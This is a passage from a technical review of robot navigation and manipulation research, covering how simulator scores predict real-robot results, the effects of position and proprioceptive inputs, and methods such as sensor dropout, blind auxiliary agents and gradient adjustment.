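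This is weaker evidence of a learned motion model than it may seem, because the robot's inputs include its current velocity, and extending its present movement in a straight line could often give a fair prediction. A second probe reduced the error to 0.44 m, but it also received the goal and the action taken just before the predicted moment. For a prediction 20 steps ahead, that action is 19 steps in the future and reflects what the robot sensed on the way.

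The sensitivity results are consistent with the account but don't confirm it. A policy that made no predictions could also fail on a robot that responded differently, because its usual commands would make the robot overshoot. A Kalman filter differs in that it relies less on a sensor when the sensor becomes less reliable. A gradual cue conflict at several noise levels could test whether the network does this too, though a network trained with one fixed level of noise may have learned only one value of K.

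Engineers can instead build the filter explicitly. *Macro-Action Topological Navigation under Noisy Localization using Reinforcement Learning* (Hakenes and Glasmachers, 2026) describes a simulated agent that corrects its predicted position by recognising visual features of mapped objects. When the features agree poorly, the filter assumes a larger measurement error, and it rejects readings that clearly contradict the prediction.

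The estimate can still drift by metres. The agent can navigate despite this because it travels in short stages between nearby places, whose estimated positions drift together, and steers by sight once its target is visible. The targets are objects that the simulator identifies for the agent, so the method would not find an unmarked point.

### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Robot trials are slow, so researchers want to know whether the best policy in simulation will also be the best on a robot. Kadian and colleagues scanned a 6.5 × 10 m room with three arrangements of cardboard boxes. They tested nine PointNav policies in the room and in its simulated copy, with 810 runs in total. They measured how well simulation predicted real performance by correlating the policies' simulated and real scores.

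With settings like those of the 2019 Habitat challenge, the correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. Almost every policy succeeded nearly all the time in simulation, but success rates on the real robot varied widely.

Part of the problem was a flaw in the simulator. An agent that walked into a wall slid along it, and the path-length calculation counted a straight line between the start and end of the slide, even if that line passed through the wall. The policies had learned to exploit this to cut corners, which failed on the real robot because it stopped when it touched something.

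Turning sliding off in the simulated tests raised the correlations to 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success. The number of policy pairs whose ranking reversed between simulation and reality fell from nine to five out of 36.

These higher figures are probably optimistic. From 22 combinations of sliding (on or off) and movement noise, the researchers chose the one that best matched the same nine policies in the same room. With so few policies, a rough 95% interval for the success correlation runs from −0.55 to 0.75 before the change and from 0.41 to 0.97 after it. The flaw is evident without these correlations, because the simulated paths passed through walls.

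The scores on the real robot also provide evidence about vision, because every policy received the same accurate position estimate from the laser. The next table gives SPL on the robot.

| Training simulator | Depth camera | Depth estimated from colour | Colour camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sliding, half the measured movement noise | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| No sliding, full movement noise | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
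| Sliding, no movement noise | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

In the first two rows, policies with depth did much better than those with colour alone, so the position reading cannot have determined performance by itself. The third row does not show this pattern. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so some of the variation may be due to chance in training.

The robot's position was accurate, so the correlations do not show whether simulation can predict how policies rank when localisation drifts. Sadek and colleagues' results partly indicate which simulated faults matter. For a policy trained only on the castle, most kinds of image noise had little effect on simulated performance, but movement noise could reduce it to the real robot's level or below. The real robot also needed far more actions than the simulated robot to cover the same route, partly because of the carpets.

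Simulated tests of other tasks also predict real results better when their conditions match those of the real tests. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared policies for handling objects and for finding the place shown in a photograph. Simulated scores predicted real ones better when the researchers matched the number of training demonstrations and stopped using a validation set to choose the best version of each network, a step that would be impractical on robots.

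### Drift in recent systems

Position errors can also arise without a faulty position sensor. *NavWAM* (2026) reports 24 real episodes in which a robot had to reach the place shown in a photograph. The researchers ran three systems from the same starting points and classified each failure from video and recorded actions. NWM, which predicts the results of a series of moves before making them, drifted away from the right area in 13 episodes and collided in seven. OmniVLA, which produces short paths directly, drifted in three and collided in seven. The paper's own system had the fewest failures of each kind.

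The paper attributes NWM's drift to heading errors that accumulate in its predictions. That is plausible, but the three systems differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not add a known localisation error to any of them. A controlled test would run each system with the same drifting localisation estimate and compare where they stopped.

The simulated ObjectNav test in *ERA* had this kind of control. With the mildest drift, the final position was off by 0.10 m and the heading by 1.2°, and success fell from 70.1% to 67.3%. With the strongest drift, the heading was off by 11.4°, but success was only slightly lower. The same drift might do more harm on a physical robot because it could coincide with blurred images or slipping wheels.

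### What physical tests add

Sensor faults on physical robots tend to occur together. A thick carpet can stop the robot while its wheels keep turning, so wheel odometry records movement that did not happen. A glass wall can cause errors in both the depth camera and the laser. Simulated noise is often independent across sensors, which lets a policy use one sensor to correct another in cases where both would fail on a robot.

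A physical test can also reveal errors in parts of the simulator that nobody thought to vary. Adding more noise to Habitat's images would not have exposed the sliding exploit, because every policy could still have slid.

Simulation remains much better for isolating causes and collecting enough data. To reliably detect a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%, researchers would need about 200 independent trials of each policy. At Kadian and colleagues' pace of six minutes per trial, each policy would take 20 hours of robot time. Researchers could use simulation to find the conditions in which reliance on vision and reliance on position lead to clearly different behaviour, then test the robot only in those conditions. They should use a tape measure, or an external tracking system that the policy does not use, to measure where the robot actually stops.

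## Training with the position signal removed or weakened

An agent with a perfect position sensor gains almost nothing by learning to locate itself from images. Researchers can change this by removing the position signal from training, making it unreliable, or slowing the learning that depends on it. They have tried this mostly with robot arms, where joint and gripper readings play a similar role. The arms often performed better in new conditions, provided their cameras showed everything the task required.

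### Blind agents that train a sighted one

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* suggested that agents might navigate better if their training encouraged the kind of memory the blind agents developed. Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2024) tested such a method in *Learning with a Mole*.

Suppose an agent sees a table, walks around the room and later bumps into the table. Training corrects the last step. The network can learn either to avoid obstacles in the current image or to remember obstacles it saw earlier. Bono and colleagues expect ordinary training to favour the first solution, which requires no memory.

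In their method, a sighted agent walks through a building and updates its hidden state as usual. At intervals, the training program passes this hidden state to auxiliary agents that receive no images, and each tries to reach a different goal. The auxiliary agents learn by imitating correct actions. When one makes a mistake, the correction also passes back through the hidden state into the sighted agent's network. An auxiliary agent can steer around a table it has never touched only if the hidden state contains information about the table, so the sighted agent has to learn to store that information.

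This phase lasted 50 million steps. The researchers then discarded the auxiliary agents, reset the sighted agent's policy and trained it on PointNav by reinforcement learning for another 50 million steps. They gave every alternative the same number of steps, and tested all the agents in simulation with and without noise.

| Training in the first phase | Success, no noise | Success, noise | SPL, noise |
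|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 74.6% | 55.8% |
| Imitation on long routes | 92.0% | 76.0% | 61.7% |
| Imitation on long routes, plus map reconstruction | 94.9% | 76.7% | 61.2% |
| Imitation on long and short routes | 94.2% | 89.6% | 74.0% |
| Blind auxiliary agents only | 92.9% | 86.8% | 68.8% |
| Blind auxiliary agents, plus imitation on long routes | 92.8% | 90.9% | 73.3% |

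The combined method beat plain reinforcement learning by 16 points under noise, but the blind agents may have contributed little to that gain. They travelled short routes, and adding short routes to ordinary imitation raised success from 76.0% to 89.6%. That control had a slightly higher SPL than the combined method, and the 1.3-point difference in success between the two could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

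The paper's main results also list 95.5% without noise next to the 90.9%, but a more detailed comparison shows that the two figures come from different versions. The version in the table gave the auxiliary agents the sighted agent's hidden state at every step. Another version copied the hidden state only once, at the start of each short route, and reached 95.5% without noise but 80.7% with noise. Bono and colleagues explain that a blind agent must update the copied memory as it moves, and these updates become inaccurate when movement is noisier than in training.

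The method's efficiency is a better argument for it. When all the auxiliary agents were blind, the sighted agent received only 2.5 million images in the first phase, a twentieth as many as in most alternatives, and still reached 86.8% under noise.

On a LoCoBot in an office with thick carpets, the combined method succeeded on 9 of 11 routes, the control with short routes on 8, and plain reinforcement learning on 5. The plain reinforcement learning agent zigzagged and turned often, which the researchers suspect helped it work out where it was.

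The agents differed more when Bono and colleagues probed their memories. The researchers decoded a map from each agent's memory and tested whether a planner could use it to reach places that were actually reachable. Under noise, this worked for 64.8% of places with the combined method, 18.4% with plain reinforcement learning and 0.6% with the short-route control. Yet the control succeeded in 89.6% of noisy episodes, so an agent can navigate well with almost no map that this probe can decode. The control's training may have discouraged it from forming such a map, because at the end of each short route the researchers moved the agent back to the long route without resetting its memory, so what it remembered about its surroundings no longer matched its location.

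The noise in these tests affected colour images, depth images and movement. The results are evidence that better visual memory helps under those conditions, but they do not show how the agents would cope with a faulty position reading.

### Sensor dropout and injected noise

Sensor dropout blanks out an input at random during training. In the earlier example of sensor fusion, with a visual error of 0.20 m and a sensor error of 0.01 m, halving the visual error reduced the expected squared error by less than a millionth of a square metre. If training blanks the sensor in a fifth of episodes, the agent has only vision in those episodes, and the same improvement is worth

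$$0.2 \times (0.20^2 - 0.10^2) = 0.006\ \text{m}^2 ,$$

about 8,000 times as much. Dropout therefore gives the agent a strong incentive to learn visual localisation. But a blank reading is easy to recognise, so the agent may still trust every reading that is present, including one that has drifted.

Noise injection addresses this by adding errors to the sensor's reading. Suppose the error is 0.50 m in a fifth of training episodes and 0.01 m in the rest. The table compares three ways of weighting the sensor.

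| Weight on sensor | Error when sensor is accurate | Error when sensor is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.9975 | 0.01 m | 0.50 m |
| Always 0.44, the best fixed weight | 0.11 m | 0.25 m |
| 0.9975 or 0.14, depending on the episode | 0.01 m | 0.19 m |

An agent that cannot recognise a faulty position sensor has to give up accuracy in episodes where the sensor works to limit the damage in episodes where it fails. To do better, it must compare the sensor reading with its images. Deciding how much to rely on the sensor is simpler when the errors are very large. For example, Weiss and colleagues' sidewalk agents performed about as well with extremely inaccurate GPS as with none.

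*When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested dropout on robot arms that learned by imitation. Across eight simulated tasks, arms trained normally on images and their own state had an average success rate of 62.8%. Randomly blanking the state during training raised this to 73.3%, about the same as training on images alone (72.6%).

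Dropout did best on a task where the arm pushes an object to a spot hidden from the cameras by a wall. It succeeded in 79.2% of trials, compared with 63.2% for images alone. The spot was always in the same place, so the state readings were useful. On physical robots, dropout succeeded in 70 of 120 trials, compared with 76 for images alone and 52 for ordinary training.

### Removing an arm's readings of its own state

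*Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* found that robot arms trained without readings of their own state did far better at new heights and horizontal positions. One of its tasks, putting a pen in a holder, shows why, since all the training took place at a table 80 cm high.

| Policy | 72 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With state readings | 0/30 | 30/30 | 0/30 |
| With height readings shifted to match the table | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
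| With errors of up to 5 cm added to the height reading | 24/30 | 30/30 | 11/30 |
| Without state readings | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |
| Without state readings, with wide-angle wrist cameras | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |

In the second row, shifting the reported height was enough to restore perfect performance, so the failures came from the policy's dependence on that number. Adding noise helped less at 90 cm, where the distance from the training height was twice the largest added error.

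Removing the readings worked only under two conditions. First, the policy had to express its actions as movements relative to the gripper's current position. If the table and the gripper both rise by 10 cm, the wrist camera's view and the correct movement stay the same. Policies that used absolute positions or joint angles succeeded in every trial at the training height and in none at new heights. Policies that used changes in joint angles also failed, because the same change moves the gripper differently when the arm starts in a different pose.

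The second condition was that the cameras showed everything relevant to the task. With only an overhead camera, success was 22% at new heights and 13% at new horizontal positions. Adding two wide-angle wrist cameras raised these figures to 98% and 58%. When the researchers removed the overhead camera, both rose to 100%. The overhead image changes when the table moves, so it can tie a policy to its training positions just as state readings can. A wrist camera can still approach the object from the same relative position as before.

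With more varied demonstrations, collected at table heights from 75 to 84 cm, the success rate at the new heights was only 12%. The policies without state readings, however, could need further training when the background changed.

### Changing the reference frame

A less drastic remedy keeps the readings but measures them from a different origin. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, studied a robot that slides along two rails behind a shop's shelves and sets fallen bottles upright. They subtracted the rail position at the start of each episode from every later one:

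$$s'_t = s_t - s_0 .$$

They made the same subtraction for the commanded rail positions.

| Rail position given to the policy | Familiar positions | New positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Relative to the start of the episode | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |

At new positions, the policy with absolute readings moved so dangerously that the researchers stopped the test and scored it as zero. The policy with relative readings did much better than the one with no readings at familiar positions, but its advantage at new positions was about one trial. Each policy also expressed actions in a different way, so the results do not isolate the effect of the readings.

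GPS+compass already does this subtraction, because it reports position relative to the start of the episode. The method would therefore help an agent with global coordinates, such as the blind agents that never succeeded outside their training building. It cannot correct drift, which builds up after the start.

### Slowing down the easier input

Lu and colleagues developed Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance (GAP) so that a policy controlling a robot arm could use the arm's state readings without learning less from images. They began with an experiment in which a policy that used only images assembled two parts. They replaced its actions, ten steps at a time, with those of a policy that also used state readings. This made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but noticeably hurt performance when the arm had to locate a part and change direction. The state readings indicate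 how the arm is moving but not where the parts are.

GAP estimates the probability ρ that the arm is in one of these transitions, and uses it to reduce how much the state branch of the network learns:

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \lambda(1-\rho)\,\eta\,\nabla_\omega L ,$$

where ω stands for the branch's weights, L is the training error, η is the normal step size and λ is fixed at 0.3. With ρ = 0.9, the branch learns a tenth as fast as with ρ = 0. The visual branch learns at the normal rate throughout. The paper's discussion describes small values of λ as reducing the state branch's learning too little, which is the reverse of what this formula gives, so the exact rule is uncertain.

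Average success on the eight simulated tasks was 80.7% with GAP, higher than with dropout or images alone. Physical robots using GAP succeeded in 99 of 120 trials. To check whether vision had improved, the researchers froze the visual branch and trained a new output layer on its features alone. With objects in unfamiliar places, success at assembly was 69% with GAP, compared with 45% without it.

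Whether the timing matters is less clear. The published procedure averages ρ over each batch of training examples. If each batch mixes moments from many parts of the task, the average will change little between batches, and GAP will mostly slow the state branch in general. A control that slowed it by a constant amount would test this. Using GAP for 90 of 100 passes through the data, instead of 50, reduced success at assembly from 94% to 72%.

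### Robots that carry on after losing the object

*ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure it called false completion, in which a robot continues a task to the end although its cameras show that the task has failed. The researchers made a robot close its gripper too early, next to a cup. The policy π₀, which uses images, an instruction and the robot's state, went on to the destination without the cup in 46 of 50 trials. When the researchers set the state input to zero, it did so in 17 trials and went back for the cup in the other 33.

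However, zeroing the state also reduced success in normal trials from 70% to 40%, which Li and colleagues attribute to the loss of information that vision could not replace. In the pen experiment, by contrast, policies trained without state readings performed perfectly at the usual table height. The difference may be partly because zeros are unlike the real readings used to train the policy, as in other sensor ablations.

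Their own system keeps the state and strengthens the visual input. A separate vision-language model examines the scene and describes the stage of the task, for example that the robot has dropped the cheese. The system converts this description into two vectors, γ and β, that adjust the policy's visual and language features P:

$$\tilde P = P + \alpha(\gamma \odot P + \beta) ,$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching elements and α is a learned strength. On eight simulated tasks with dropped, swapped or rearranged objects, average success rose from 36% for π₀ to 59%. On the dropped-object tasks, a version with a larger vision-language model reached 65.2%, but only 38.6% with α set to zero.

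This is good evidence that the description helps, but weaker evidence that π₀'s problem was an imbalance between its inputs. The system contains a second model that can recognise a dropped object, so its success may come from better image recognition.

### Starting poses that reveal the answer

Jung and Park found a shortcut in their training data for a simulated humanoid that had to pick up an apple with the appropriate hand. In the original 306 demonstrations, the humanoid started in one pose when the apple was on the left and another when it was on the right, so a policy could choose a hand from the starting pose, without using vision to find the apple.

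They replaced these with 304 demonstrations from eight starting poses, with the apple appearing on both sides for each pose. Average success across six test poses rose from 5.8% to 63.3% with one camera, and from 14.2% to 72.5% with added wrist cameras. The amount of data barely changed, so the improvement came from its composition. Jung and Park used more varied poses and broke the link between pose and apple position at the same time, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

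In one pose, the policy with wrist cameras still wrongly reached with its right hand in seven of eight trials when the apple was on the left. Changing two joints of the right arm to match another pose reduced this to none of four trials, and making the reverse change in that other pose raised it from none of 12 to all seven. Changing two other joints did not have this effect. The pose therefore affected which hand the policy used, but the joint changes also altered what the cameras could see of the robot's body, so it is unclear whether the policy detected the pose through its joint sensors or its cameras.

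Success was only 30% for a different pose, and adding demonstrations from two similar poses raised it to 75%. The study covers one task, one robot and one family of policies.

### Driving planners scored on recordings

In driving, some tests make this kind of reliance hard to detect. A planner receives a recorded scene and predicts the car's path over the next few seconds, and the test measures how far that prediction is from the human driver's path. If a car is on a straight road at 10 m/s, predicting that it will be 30 m ahead in three seconds is usually about right.

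In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) gave a simple network the car's speed and past motion but no camera or laser data. It predicted the human driver's path about as accurately as planners that used these sensors, although those planners did better on collisions. A good score for path accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a planner uses its cameras.

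The predicted path never affects the recording, so a planner does not have to live with its mistakes, as a PointNav agent does.

### When a robot's own state is the better evidence

State readings can also correct vision. *ACiT* (2026) describes a robot whose gripper closes without catching a cube. The cube is still nearby, so the image may look much as it would after a successful grasp, but the gripper has closed further than it could around a cube. The paper's policy prioritizes the robot's state, and in this example it backs off and tries again. In the trials the researchers inspected, the comparison policies kept searching in the same place.

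Li and colleagues found the opposite in a similar situation, where the state readings led the robot to carry on. The training data may explain the difference. *ACiT*'s demonstrations included failed grasps followed by new attempts, so its policy could learn to recognize an empty gripper from its state readings. If every closed gripper in the training data meant a successful grasp, nothing in that data would teach a policy to distinguish degrees of closure.

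Some tasks hardly need vision. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) trained humanoids to handle objects such as a football and a suitcase using only their sense of their own bodies. Estimates of an object's state became more accurate after the robot touched it, much as blind navigation agents learn about walls by bumping into them. Adding state readings with GAP raised success from 43.6% to 53.0% in Lu and colleagues' task of threading a pin through a hole, so even a policy with good vision could benefit from state readings.

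Another option is to train the network to predict position or state. In *VGGT-DP*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an arm's visual features to predict its joint angles and position. Average success on ten tasks was 36.6%, compared with 28.6% for the better of two earlier methods. But they also used a new image encoder and kept the state as an input, so the prediction may not have caused the gain. Random camera rotations of up to 5° reduced success on one task from 39% to 5%.

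*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) provides clearer evidence from navigation. Its basic street-navigation agent performed better when it also learned to predict its heading, while an agent without vision did poorly. The improvement from predicting heading fits the modest gain Datta and colleagues got in PointNav with a similar training target.

### How far the results carry over to navigation

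The arm experiments are most relevant to ObjectNav because an arm without state readings can still see the pen holder, just as an ObjectNav agent can see its target. Removing the position reading is a much harsher change in PointNav, where the goal is a point with no visible marker.

The faults also differ. Most of the arms failed because a correct reading had an unfamiliar value, such as a height of 90 cm. Standard PointNav avoids much of this problem because its coordinates reset each episode and its actions are relative to the agent. The main risk in PointNav is a wrong reading that looks normal.

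Most of the robot arms also learned by imitating a few hundred demonstrations or fewer, while PointNav agents may train on rewards for billions of steps. Lu and colleagues repeated some experiments with policies that continued to learn from their own attempts. On the assembly task, the policy with images and state succeeded in 78% of trials, compared with 88% for images alone and 94% with GAP. The imbalance is therefore not limited to learning from fixed recordings, although these policies had started with imitation.

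A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical PointNav agents, one with exact positions and the other with positions that drift by different amounts in different episodes. Researchers would then give both agents a drifting sensor and record how often each hit an obstacle and how far from the goal it stopped. If the second agent stopped closer to the goal than its sensor readings alone would allow, it would have learned to use its images to correct its position.
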